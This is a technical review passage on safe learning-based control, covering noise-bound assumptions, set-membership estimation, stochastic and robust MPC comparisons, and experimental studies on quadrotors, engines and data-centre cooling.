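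For nonlinear systems with known basis functions, the main question is whether random inputs provide enough excitation. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* that they do if the system is stable, the noise and inputs are bounded and not purely discrete, and every basis function has a convergent power series around each point. Polynomials and sines, including the functions in the earlier robot-arm example, meet the power series condition. Piecewise linear functions generally do not, and a known counterexample shows that random inputs can fail to identify a system with such functions. For bilinear systems, in which inputs can multiply states, *Achieving $\widetilde{O}(1/\epsilon)$ Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) shows that about $1/\epsilon$ samples are enough for an accuracy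 of $\epsilon$, which is again the $1/T$ rate.

### Learning only what affects decisions

All these rates require excitation in every direction, which can conflict with good control. Xu and Li (2026), in *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits*, avoid this requirement in a simpler decision problem. In each round, an agent picks one of several options, each described by a vector $X$ of $k$ known features, and receives the reward $\theta^* \cdot X$ plus bounded noise. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

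The algorithm keeps a set of possible parameters and picks the option with the highest reward under any of them. With high probability, its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $k^3 \log T$. The usual methods based on confidence regions have bounds of order $k\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.7.

The agent doesn't need excitation because it can ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect its choice. For example, if all the feature vectors lie on one line, the data give no information about the perpendicular direction, but no reward depends on that direction. The regret in a round is at most the uncertainty along the chosen feature vector. When this uncertainty is large, noise near its bound is likely to cut away a substantial part of the set. Each such cut shrinks the smallest ellipsoid around a slightly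 enlarged copy of the set by at least a fixed factor. This limits the number of large cuts, and therefore the total regret.

This result also needs a tight noise bound, which is a strong assumption for some rewards. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. The noise is then either $1-r$ or $-r$, so anyone who knows its exact bounds already knows $r$. The result therefore doesn't contradict the known lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for such problems.

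In simulations with five parameters and ten options per round, the algorithm had much lower regret than two standard methods after a short exploration phase. The noise was uniform or truncated Gaussian, and the algorithm knew its exact bound. The result doesn't carry over directly to safe control, because in this setting the algorithm's choices don't affect its later options and no choice is unsafe. But it suggests that a controller could perform well without learning every parameter.

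### The cost of a growing list of constraints

The exact parameter set takes more computation to use as it shrinks, because the number of inequalities defining it keeps growing. In the Boeing example, the inequalities separate by state, so after 1,000 steps each linear program has 6 unknowns and 2,000 inequalities.

Most of these inequalities are redundant. In the scalar example, a new observation at $x = 5$ changes the set only if its disturbance is the largest or smallest so far. This happens about 14 times on average in the first 1,000 observations, so the controller could discard the rest without changing the set. In several dimensions it is harder to tell which observations matter. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) uses a threshold to choose which observations to keep, and proves that the set built from them still converges.

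Lu and colleagues and Köhler and colleagues also avoid this growth by using simpler shapes. However, the $1/T$ theorem covers only the exact set, and Li and colleagues say the convergence rates of such approximations are unknown.

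## Simulated and physical comparisons

Closed-loop tests show how often a controlled system breaks its limits and how much performance it loses by being cautious. They can also include model errors that calculated margins leave out. Their results depend on the noise, prior knowledge and risk target the experimenter chooses, so a comparison of the same two controllers can come out very differently from one study to the next.

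### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should test every controller under the same noise, ideally with the same random sequences, because the noise distribution can determine the result. By the margins calculated earlier, the same robust controller can look slightly conservative under uniform noise and badly conservative under near-Gaussian noise with the same bound.

The controllers also need the same feedback structure and the same knowledge of the model. Comparing a robust plan with fixed inputs to a stochastic plan with feedback would mostly measure the value of feedback. Prior knowledge varies even more. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, methods based on linear regression need a linear structure or known basis functions, while model-free reinforcement learning needs no knowledge of the dynamics but does not guarantee safety on its own.

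The risk targets being compared must cover the same period. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a chance constraint at one stage does not automatically give a guarantee for all stages together. A controller held to a 5% risk per run would look needlessly cautious beside one allowed 5% per step.

A controller can usually lower its cost by ignoring a limit, so cost means little without the violation rate. The size of the violations also matters. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) notes that chance constraints restrict only how often violations occur, so two controllers with the same violation rate can differ greatly in how far they exceed the limit.

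A learning controller's violation rate during the first steps needs to be reported separately from its average over the whole run. A controller that violates its limit in 5 of the first 10 steps of a 1,000-step run, and never afterwards, has an average violation rate of 0.5%. This would meet a 5% target even though the controller was unsafe when it had the least data.

### Comparisons among stochastic controllers

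*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) tests several controllers on 5,000 random disturbance sequences. At the worst time step, two versions of a new method satisfied the constraint in 69.4% and 69.7% of runs, apparently against a target of 70%. Their average costs were $-18.9$ and $-19.7$, where lower is better. An older method, CLP, satisfied the constraint at least 91.2% of the time, so it used less than a third of the permitted risk, and its cost was higher at every risk level tested. Another method, IF, had a low cost, but the paper disregards it as meaningless because IF violated the constraint so often. Costs rose with the required probability of satisfaction.

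*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) proposes a controller for noise whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, a class that includes all bounded zero-mean noise. In the test environments, worst-case robust MPC found no feasible solution because its sets of possible errors were too large. The proposed controller met its target of satisfying the constraints more than 95% of the time, and had a lower average cost than a distributionally robust controller that used only the variance.

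Infeasibility is the most extreme form of conservatism, but how much it counts against robust MPC depends on whether the assumed bound was tight. The success rate also has limited precision because it comes from 100 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk at a given step is below 5% requires at most one violation in 100 runs. Three violations would be compatible with a risk of 7.5%.

### Switching between robust and stochastic control

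Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, combine the two approaches in one controller that limits the share of time steps with constraint violations. They cite building climate control as an application, where a European standard permits rooms to be outside their comfort range 5% of the time.

Their controller keeps a running score $\alpha_t$. If $\alpha$ is the permitted violation rate and $v_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, the score changes by

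$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \eta(\alpha - v_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The score rises slowly while the system stays within its limits and drops sharply after a violation. A lower score makes the controller plan for a larger set of disturbances. When another violation would bring the score below a chosen floor, the controller imposes the robust constraint for the whole noise set $W$, which makes that violation impossible. Adding up the changes gives

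$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_0 - \alpha_t}{\eta\, t}.$$

If the score never falls below its starting value $\alpha_0$, the average violation rate is at most $\alpha$ at every time $t$. To guarantee this, the controller also keeps the state in a set from which it can always return to robust operation. The proof needs a valid noise bound, but the bound need not be tight and the disturbances need not be independent. An inaccurate estimate of the likely disturbances affects the cost but not the guarantee.

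With $\alpha = 5\%$, the average can stay within its limit from the start only if the first 19 steps have no violations, since one violation in 19 steps is already 5.3%. The controller therefore begins as a robust controller and can first risk a violation at step 20. A weaker guarantee, which limits only the long-run average, allows earlier violations.

Neither version prevents violations from clustering. After 1,000 steps without a violation, the average limit would permit 52 in a row. That may be acceptable for room temperature but not for the distance to an obstacle. In Shi and Jones's simulations, their controller had a lower total cost than existing methods at several target rates while respecting the average limit.

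### The engine-control study

Chen and Doerschel apply their distributionally robust controller to a petrol engine that ignites its fuel mixture by compression instead of a spark. This produces less nitrogen oxide and soot, but one irregular cycle can disturb the next. The controller adjusts the valve timing, fuel injection and water injection. It has to keep the combustion midpoint between 4 and 11 degrees of crankshaft rotation after the piston's highest position, with a target of 7 degrees. It also tracks a changing reference for the mean cylinder pressure, which determines the torque, and limits how fast the pressure rises.

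The noise bound comes from measurements on an engine test bed. The recorded disturbances include model errors, sensor noise and the randomness of combustion. Chen and Doerschel enclose them in a polytope, using principal component analysis to keep its shape simple. The simulations generate noise from a separate disturbance model, so they do not test whether the polytope would contain every disturbance on a real engine.

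Both controllers in the comparison are distributionally robust and use the same Wasserstein ball, with a radius of 0.008 around 15 sampled disturbance trajectories. They differ only in their feedback. Tube MPC uses a fixed correction rule, while the new controller optimises how each planned input responds to earlier disturbances. The fixed rule is a special case of the optimised one, so under mild conditions the new controller can start from a set of states at least as large. The results over 60 simulated runs were:

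| | Optimised feedback | Tube MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of combustion midpoint | 2.26 | 2.43 |
| Above 11 degrees | 1.52% | 2.07% |
| Below 4 degrees | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Outside either limit | 2.51% | 2.84% |

Optimised feedback kept the average midpoint close to 7 degrees, whereas tube MPC let it settle too high. Optimised feedback also followed the pressure reference more closely and reacted faster to sudden changes. The two groups of runs differed significantly (rank-sum test, $p = 0.0016$). However, the difference in total violations was small, and tube MPC did slightly better at the lower limit.

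The chance constraint permitted a 10% risk of violation over a whole four-step plan, while the table counts individual samples. A 2.5% rate per sample could add up to 10% over four steps if violations rarely occurred in the same plan, so the lower rate does not mean that both controllers were four times too cautious.

The Wasserstein ball's radius of 0.008 was probably tuned, without a statistical guarantee. With 15 samples and 95% confidence, the formula from the section on safety margins gives a radius of 0.63 times the width of the noise range, even for a scalar disturbance. A radius of 0.008 would therefore be large enough only if the disturbances spanned at most about 0.013 in the study's normalised units.

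Both controllers use the same noise model, so the study isolates the benefit of better feedback. It does not measure how much performance a fully robust controller would lose. The better feedback also makes the optimisation problem larger, because the proof of recursive feasibility requires many extra constraints and variables, and Chen and Doerschel name real-time computation as an open problem.

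### Quadrotors learning to fly

Among tests on physical machines, an early and influential one is by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. A quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path without hitting the floor or the ceiling, 2.8 m above it. Its model was

$$\text{vertical acceleration} = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x),$$

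where $u$ is the thrust command, $g$ is gravity and the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ come from a test on a scale. The unknown term $d(x)$ is a fixed function of height and speed that stands for everything the model leaves out.

A safety filter computes the safe set, which contains the states from which the quadrotor can avoid the floor and ceiling for every disturbance $d(x)$ in an assumed range. If full thrust gives an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² in the model, a quadrotor falling at 3 m/s needs $3^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.9$ m to stop. If the disturbance can pull it down by another 1.5 m/s², it needs up to $3^2/(2 \times 3.5) \approx 1.29$ m. The learner can take any action inside the safe set, but the filter takes over at the edge.

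In one flight, the learner started with all its parameters at zero and the assumed range was fixed at ±1.5 m/s². The quadrotor began in mid-air and immediately fell. At the edge of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The filter then intervened repeatedly, which slowed learning because the data no longer reflected the learner's own commands. After about 40 seconds the learner could climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the path and needed the filter only during fast descents.

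In another flight, Fisac and colleagues started with the same range but then learned a better one. They subtracted the predicted acceleration from the measured one to obtain samples of $d(x)$, and fitted a Gaussian process to them. The fitted process gives a mean and a standard deviation at every state. The 95% interval at each state became the new range, and the filter recomputed its safe set from this range in about two seconds.

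After 10 seconds of data, the learned range was too narrow and the safe set too large. A statistical range can exclude the true value, unlike a parameter set with a valid noise bound, so the framework keeps updating the probability that $d(x)$ lies within the range used for the safe set. The filter takes over when this probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the range is −1 to 1 and new measurements move the estimated mean from 0 to 0.8 without changing the standard deviation, the probability drops from 95% to 65%.

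This check kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a new calculation, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a smaller safe set that was still larger than the initial one. The flight path left the initial safe set but stayed within the final one, even before the filter had computed it.

In the last test, the experimenters deliberately violated the model's assumptions. They flew a lighter quadrotor with an assumed range of ±2 m/s² and turned on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor directed some of its thrust sideways to hold its position against the airflow, which created an unmodelled vertical disturbance. Without the online check, it hit the ground repeatedly even though the robust safety filter was active. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

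The successful flight does not prove that the check always works. The check uses only the current state, and Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic without a global safety guarantee. A stronger version would check a boundary of states around the quadrotor, but that takes too much computation for many robots.

### Data-centre cooling

Researchers at Google developed a robust-optimisation method for exploring safely in data centres, but the published deployment used a simpler method. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) start with an action known to be safe, such as running the fans and water flow at high settings. They then look for the largest ball of actions around it in which any sequence is safe.

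The method assumes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise. Least squares gives an estimate $[\hat A\;\hat B]$ and a radius $\epsilon$ such that the true matrices lie within $\epsilon$ of the estimate with, for example, 95% confidence. For a limit $s$ on one state variable, with $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ the corresponding rows of $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, an action $u$ passes the one-step test if

$$\hat a \cdot x + \hat b \cdot u + \epsilon\,\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2} \;\le\; s .$$

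The last term is the ellipsoid margin from the first section, applied to uncertainty about the model. It doesn't account for the noise, because the test requires only that the expected state stay within the limit. If the expected state is exactly at the limit, Gaussian noise causes a violation half the time. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues also define a stricter test that limits the probability of violation, but their experiments use the expectation-based test.

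For longer sequences, the algorithm searches for a model and a series of actions that would break the limit. If it finds none, it treats the ball as safe and tries a larger one. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it may miss the worst case and accept an unsafe ball. The implementation is therefore weaker than a robust constraint, and there is also a 5% chance that the model set is wrong.

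The experiments simulated one cooling unit with five state variables and two controls. When the model error exceeded 2.15% of the size of the true matrices, the algorithm allowed only the original safe action. The controller learns little from repeating one constant action, so it also needed a small initial ball of actions already known to be safe.

Exploring in several balls at once was faster than exploring in one. After 20,000 samples, about a week on a single unit, the actual error was 0.0045 with several balls and 0.0075 with one. The algorithm used error bounds of 0.0224 and 0.0305 respectively, four to five times the actual errors.

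Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a controller on the server floor of a large commercial data centre. The controller explored by making small random changes to fan speeds and water valves, without computing safe balls. Each setting had to stay within a range that had been safe in the past, and could change only by a limited amount every 30 seconds. After three hours, MPC took over with a linear model. Its optimisation constrained the controls but not the temperatures or pressures, for which the cost function only penalised deviations from target values.

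Deliberate exploration led to the lowest average operating cost. The model trained on three hours of random changes led to a cost of 110, compared with 118 for a model trained on a week of normal operation and 140 for a model trained on three hours of data from a controller that always treated its current estimate as correct.

Lazic and colleagues also compared a day of MPC with a week under the existing local controllers, using the same temperature and pressure targets. The average cost was 117 for MPC and 142 for the local controllers. MPC cost more when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, but less in all other conditions. The monetary saving was 6%, or about 9% when MPC controlled the air temperature at the servers directly.

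These figures show lower cost but provide little evidence about safety. The cost comparison uses only the 74% of data in which temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, which leaves out the largest deviations. The paper gives histograms of the deviations but no violation rate, and the noise in the working data centre had no known bound.

### Bounded noise with a probabilistic guarantee

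The 2025 method of Prajapat and colleagues plans for every disturbance within a known bound, but its guarantee is probabilistic, as the first section noted. Its model set is a confidence region computed with a Gaussian process. For each component $f_i$ of the dynamics, the set contains functions that satisfy

$$|f_i(z) - \mu_i(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta_i}\,\sigma_i(z), \qquad \sqrt{\beta_i} = B_i + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \sigma^{-2}K_i) + 2\ln(n/\delta)} .$$

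Here $z$ is the state and input, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of state variables. The matrix $K_i$ measures how similar the observed points are, and $\sigma$ describes the spread of the noise. $B_i$ is a known limit on the kernel norm of $f_i$, like $\Gamma$ in the earlier section on unknown nonlinear functions.

At every update, the controller keeps only the functions that satisfy this inequality, so the set never grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true dynamics throughout the run. In the tube MPC of Lei and colleagues, $\delta$ also covers the whole run.

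At the first step, the statistical part makes the set larger than necessary. With no data, $B_i = 1$, four state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_i}$ is 3.96. The norm limit alone gives a multiplier of 1 that holds with certainty. A controller could therefore use the norm limit until the data improve on it, as in the earlier example with Gaussian noise.

To learn, the controller looks for a plan that is safe under every model in the set and would reach an informative state under at least one of them. The controller gains information if the system reaches that state, and if it doesn't, the model that predicted it would is shown to be wrong. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this process learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, though the noise bound limits how fine that accuracy can be. The controller also cannot discover a safe way of operating that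 can only be reached through actions that might be unsafe. In car-racing and drone examples, it quickly approached the best possible performance while staying safe.

### What a test without violations can show

If $N$ independent runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation per run is, with 95% confidence, at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is 4.9% for 60 runs and 3.0% for 100. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single run, such as a quadrotor flight or the wheeled-robot simulation by Farokhi and colleagues, gives a limit of 95%. Counting time steps instead of runs would exaggerate the evidence, because steps within a run share the same model error and often the same conditions. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested.

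Random tests are especially weak evidence for a worst-case guarantee. In the running example, full braking from $x = 11$ cannot guarantee safety, because four disturbances of 1 in a row carry the state past 12. With uniform noise, the chance of a violation within those four steps is about 3 in 100 million, so a million random runs would have about a 97% chance of showing no violation. Applying $w = 1$ at every step reveals the violation in one run.

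## When the noise bound is wrong or unknown

A worst-case guarantee holds only if every disturbance stays within the assumed noise bound. If the bound is too large, the designer can calculate in advance how much performance this sacrifices. If it is too small, the guarantee is void, and the designer may not find out until a large disturbance arrives.

### Errors in both directions

In the running example, $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$ with $|x| \le 12$ and $|u| \le 3$, an assumed noise bound $\hat w$ between 0.6 and 2.5 gives the safe set $|x| \le 15 - 5\hat w$, as calculated earlier. If $\hat w$ is above 2.5, there is no safe set. To stay in the safe set under any noise within the assumed bound, the controller must keep the predicted next state within $15 - 6\hat w$ of zero.

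| Assumed bound | Half-width of safe set | Largest permitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the true bound is 1, a designer who assumes 2 unnecessarily excludes half of the safe states. If the designer assumes 2.5, the only permitted input is $u = -1.2x$, so a learner cannot explore.

Suppose the designer assumes a noise bound of 1 but the true bound is 1.2. The safety filter accepts any prediction up to 9, so a disturbance of 1.2 can carry the state to 10.2, outside the supposed safe set, in one step. This can happen even from $x = 5$ if the learner applies $u = 3$. At 10.2 the filter would need an input of $-3.24$, so its problem has no solution. The best remaining action is full braking, which brings the state back to 9.24 if there is no further noise, but six more disturbances of 1.2 would push it past 12.

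The largest bound a controller can tolerate from a state $x$ with $|x| \ge 2.5$ is $(15 - |x|)/5$, which is 1.4 at $x = 8$. Comparing this number with plausible disturbances shows how much error in the bound the system can tolerate. *Anytime Primal--Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem for robust MPC and leaves nonlinear and time-varying systems to future work.

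### How too small a bound corrupts the parameter set

In the earlier scalar system $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$, $0.8 \le a \le 1.2$ and the assumed noise bound is 1. The true value is $a = 1$, but disturbances can reach 1.2 in magnitude. At $x = 5$ and $u = 0$, a disturbance of $-1.2$ gives a next state of 3.8. Set-membership estimation keeps only values with $|3.8 - 5a| \le 1$, so the set becomes $0.8 \le a \le 0.96$. This set excludes the true value, and later observations cannot restore it because the set never grows.

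The two errors then add up. At $x = -5$ with $u = 0$, the controller computes a lower bound of $-5.8$ on the next state, but a disturbance of $-1.2$ takes the state to $-6.2$. Half of this $0.4$ gap comes from the wrong noise bound and half from the wrong model.

A later observation may expose the problem. If the system returns to $x = 5$ and the disturbance is $+1.2$, the next state of 6.2 requires $a$ to be at least 1.04, which leaves the parameter set empty. An empty set proves that at least one assumption is false, since the true parameter would otherwise still be in it. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) shows that its own controller's uncertainty sets stay non-empty at all times if the assumptions hold.

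However, an empty set does not show which assumption is false. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) points out that a fault that changes the system's parameters can also empty the set, because the data from before and after the fault come from different systems. In that case, a designer who enlarged the noise bound would be correcting the wrong assumption.

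A non-empty set doesn't prove the assumptions true either. Suppose the noise always lies between $-1.2$ and $0.8$ and every observation happens at $x = 5$. The value $a = 0.96$ then fits all the data with disturbances between $-1$ and $1$, so the set never becomes empty, although it may exclude the true value from early on. Data from other states could reveal the error, but in this example the observation that reveals it, at $x = -5$, comes from a disturbance that the safety margin should have covered.

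### Why data cannot certify a bound

When the dynamics are known, the controller can at least recover every past disturbance exactly. Suppose it records 300 independent disturbances and none exceeds the bound. If the true probability of an exceedance were 1% per step, such a record would occur with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$, so the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is about 1%. Reducing the limit to one in a million takes about three million steps without an exceedance, and no finite record reduces it to zero. The record also does not limit the size of an exceedance, which could be 1.1 or 5.

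*Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC* (Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli, 2020) applies the same calculation to a system whose noise bound is known but whose designer doesn't know all the state constraints, such as a new wall next to a robot arm. The system repeats a task, and the controller estimates the constraints from earlier runs, revising the estimate only after a violation. After 299 successful runs in a row with the same estimate, the probability of failure per run is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

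A designer who tests a noise bound this way must restart the count after every revision. Repeated testing also weakens the confidence. If the designer tests five inadequate bounds, each at the 95% level, the chance that at least one passes can approach 23%.

When no failures are acceptable, Bujarbaruah and colleagues use the convex hull of the states that have satisfied the constraints so far. The true constraint set is convex, so it contains this hull, and a controller that stays in the hull is safe. The same construction fails for noise because a robust controller needs a set that contains the true noise set, whereas the convex hull of past disturbances lies inside it. Data alone therefore cannot confirm that a noise set is large enough, though they can show that it is too small.

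### Where noise bounds come from

The most reliable bounds come from physical limits. A neighbouring pump cannot deliver more than its maximum flow, and the rounding error of a digital sensor is at most half a step. If several bounded disturbances act at once, their worst cases add up. In the running example, suppose the sensor error $e$ is at most 0.1 in magnitude. The measured state then follows the same equation with the disturbance $w(t) + e(t+1) - 1.2e(t)$. This raises the noise bound from 1 to 1.22 and reduces the half-width of the safe set from 10 to 8.9.

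Model errors can also enter as bounded noise. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* uses a ball of radius

$$\bar w = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \bar v)\,\bar\delta$$

as the disturbance set for its tube. Here $\bar\delta$ bounds the model error, $\bar v$ bounds the control signal, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants of the design. If the designer knows that the inputs will respect the actuator limits, a smaller radius may be enough. The bound applies only within a stated operating region. While the controller keeps the state there, the argument is consistent, but if the state leaves the region, the noise bound may fail at the same time as the safety constraint.

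Other common sources of the bound are statistical. Wei and colleagues suggest taking it from a sensor's noise-equivalent standard deviation, from an analysis of variances or quantiles, or from experience. Gaussian noise exceeds a bound of three standard deviations in 0.27% of steps, or about one in 370. A controller that uses this bound satisfies a chance constraint, not a robust one, even if its proof assumes the bound always holds.

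The bound must also cover errors introduced by the estimation method. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) uses set-membership estimation with measurements of how fast the state changes, so its bound must cover errors in those measurements as well as every disturbance in the recorded data.

### Learning the bound from data

Li and colleagues estimate an unknown noise bound together with the model. They first compute the smallest bound that is consistent with the data:

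$$\underline w_T = \min_{\theta}\ \max_{0 \le t < T} \|x(t+1) - \theta z(t)\|_\infty ,$$

where $z$ contains the states and inputs. This is a linear program. For the true parameter, the expression inside the norm is the actual disturbance, so $\underline w_T$ can never exceed the true bound $\bar w$. The gap between them satisfies

$$\bar w - \underline w_T \;\le\; b_z \operatorname{diam}(\Theta_T) + \Big(\bar w - \max_{0 \le t < T} \|w(t)\|_\infty\Big),$$

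where $b_z$ limits the size of $z$, and $\Theta_T$ is the parameter set for the true bound. The first term arises because a slightly wrong model can absorb some of the noise, and the second because the largest possible disturbance may not have occurred yet.

UCB-SME (set-membership estimation with an upper confidence bound) adds a correction $\delta_T$ to $\underline w_T$ and uses the sum, $\hat w_T = \underline w_T + \delta_T$, as the noise bound. At any given time $T$, the resulting set contains the true parameter with probability at least $1 - 3\epsilon$, where the designer chooses $\epsilon$. By the theorem on loose bounds, the set's diameter is at most proportional to $\delta_T$, which falls like $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, for uniform or truncated Gaussian noise.

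Choosing $\delta_T$ is difficult. In the scalar example with every observation at $x = 5$, $\underline w_T$ is half the distance between the largest and smallest disturbances so far. For uniform noise between $-1$ and 1, it averages 0.98 after 100 observations. A designer who knows that the noise is uniform, but not its range, can raise the estimate by 5% and have a valid bound with 95% confidence. For the near-Gaussian noise used earlier, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and a cut-off at $\pm 1$, the estimate averages only 0.50 after 100 observations and 0.65 after 1,000. Raising 0.50 by 5% gives about half the true bound. The right correction depends on disturbances that have not happened, so choosing it requires an assumption about the distribution near its limits.

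In the theorem, $\delta_T$ depends on how often the noise comes near its bound and on how strongly the data excite the system. In the early steps, the proof sets $\delta_T = 2\bar w$, twice the unknown bound. UCB-SME therefore can't provide a noise bound for the first step.

Using the method in a controller raises two further problems. First, the guarantee covers only one time $T$, not a whole run. Second, $\hat w_T$ can rise when a new largest disturbance occurs. The parameter set can then grow, so the earlier proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies. Intersecting each new set with the previous ones would prevent growth, but the probabilities of error at different times could then add up.

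Li and colleagues tested UCB-SME on the Boeing 747 model with the correction

$$\delta_T = 0.01\,\frac{n^{1.5} p^2 \max_t \|x(t)\|}{T},$$

where $n = 4$ is the number of states and $p = 6$ the number of states and inputs together. The form follows the theorem, but they chose the factor 0.01 by hand. The parameter set was smaller than the 90% least-squares region and shrank faster. The estimates $\underline w_T$ and $\hat w_T$ approached the true bound of 2 from below and above. The test shows that the method can work well with a tuned factor, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee. Li and colleagues also mention $\underline w_T$ itself as a possible approximation after very long runs. That would be risky for safety, because any bound below the true one can exclude the true parameter.

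### Set-membership estimation without a noise bound

*Beyond Bounded Noise* replaces the limit on each disturbance with a limit on the noise's sample covariance. The method assumes independent, zero-mean, sub-Gaussian noise with a known covariance, and dynamics that are linear in the unknown parameters. For scalar noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a candidate model survives $N$ observations if

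$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(x(t+1) - \theta z(t)\big)^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2 .$$

With several states, the same condition applies in every direction. One large disturbance has little effect on an average over many steps, so it need not exclude the true parameter from the set. For Gaussian noise and $n$ states, $\kappa = \sqrt n + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ ensures that the set contains the true parameter with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each $N$. For two states and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $\kappa \approx 4.13$.

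An error in the assumed covariance has a similar effect to an error in a noise bound. If the assumed covariance is too large, the set may never shrink to a single point. If it is too small in some direction, the set eventually becomes empty, because even the least-squares model leaves errors that are too large. The designer can therefore test the assumption by checking whether the set is empty, but the test is statistical, because the set can still be empty with a small probability when the covariance is correct.

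The test needs a lot of data. The paper simulates a two-state oscillator with an assumed standard deviation of 1 and a true value of 1.1. By the formula above, detecting this 10% error typically takes more than 1,000 samples. The method did detect it, whereas a standard confidence region kept producing controllers with no indication of the error. That region contained the true parameters in 93% of cases instead of the specified 95%, but with 100 repetitions the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the assumed value was correct, the standard region led to the optimal controller faster.

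The method also works for nonlinear systems with known basis functions, which that confidence region does not cover. But it learns slowly. Its convergence theorem gives a $1/\sqrt N$ rate for the squared error, so the guaranteed radius of the set shrinks only like $N^{-1/4}$. In a nonlinear example with three parameters, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 10 million reduced the set's volume by a factor of about 1,000, and thus its radius by a factor of about 10.

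The paper's controllers have probabilistic guarantees of stability and performance, but no limits on states or inputs. A designer could require a state limit to hold for every model in the set, but would still need a chance constraint to handle the noise.

### Learning-based MPC under unbounded noise

In *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) control an unknown linear system under unbounded noise without an initial parameter set or a stabilising controller. At each update, the controller estimates the model by regularised least squares and uses the estimate as if it were correct. It switches between MPC and a simpler rule designed to bring the state to zero as quickly as the input limit allows. It also adds random excitation of size up to $C$. Both rules keep their inputs within $u_{\max} - C$, so the total input never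 exceeds $u_{\max}$.

The input limit therefore holds with certainty from the first step, however large the noise is. The guarantee for the state is much weaker. At each time after some finite $t_1$, the state satisfies

$$|x(t)| \le \eta(t) + c$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, where $\eta(t)$ decays to zero. The constant $c$ follows from the system, the noise and the controller settings, so the designer cannot set it equal to a safety limit. Nor can the designer calculate $t_1$ in advance, since it depends on the unknown dynamics.

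The noise must be independent and sub-Gaussian with zero mean, and the designer must know lower bounds on its variance and on how strongly the inputs affect the state. The system matrix must also satisfy $\|A\| \le 1$, which rules out the running example. In that example, once $|x|$ exceeds 15, the state grows even under full braking and without noise. Gaussian noise would eventually push $|x|$ past 15, so no controller with this input limit could keep the state bounded.

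Lei and colleagues simulated a system with two states and two inputs in 20 runs of 8,000 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the input limit was 6, half of which went to excitation. They plot the states and estimation errors averaged over the runs, which can hide large excursions in individual runs. The simulation illustrates the algorithm but does not test the theorem's guarantee, because with the chosen switching thresholds the theorem requires a prediction horizon of more than 33 steps, and the simulation used 5.

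### Recovering after a violation

If a disturbance exceeds the noise bound, the designer can enlarge the bound, soften the constraints, or switch to a backup controller. Each can restore a guarantee, but under different conditions.

Enlarging the bound works if the new bound is valid and the current state lies in the new, smaller safe set. If the disturbance of 1.2 in the running example occurs near $x = 0$, the controller can raise the bound to 1.2 and continue with the safe set $|x| \le 9$. If the disturbance takes the state to 10.2, the state is outside that set and enlarging the bound no longer works. The controller could leave room for a later increase by limiting its predictions to 7.8, since a disturbance of 1.2 would then take the state no further than 9. But a controller that assumes a bound of 1.2 from the start has the same limit, so being able to recover from any disturbance up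 to 1.2 is as restrictive here as being robust to it.

A controller that learns its model must also rebuild the parameter set, because the old one may exclude the true parameter. It can recompute the set from stored data with the larger bound, or return to the initial set if it has discarded the data. Either way the set may grow, so recursive feasibility holds again only if the new problem has a solution at the current state.

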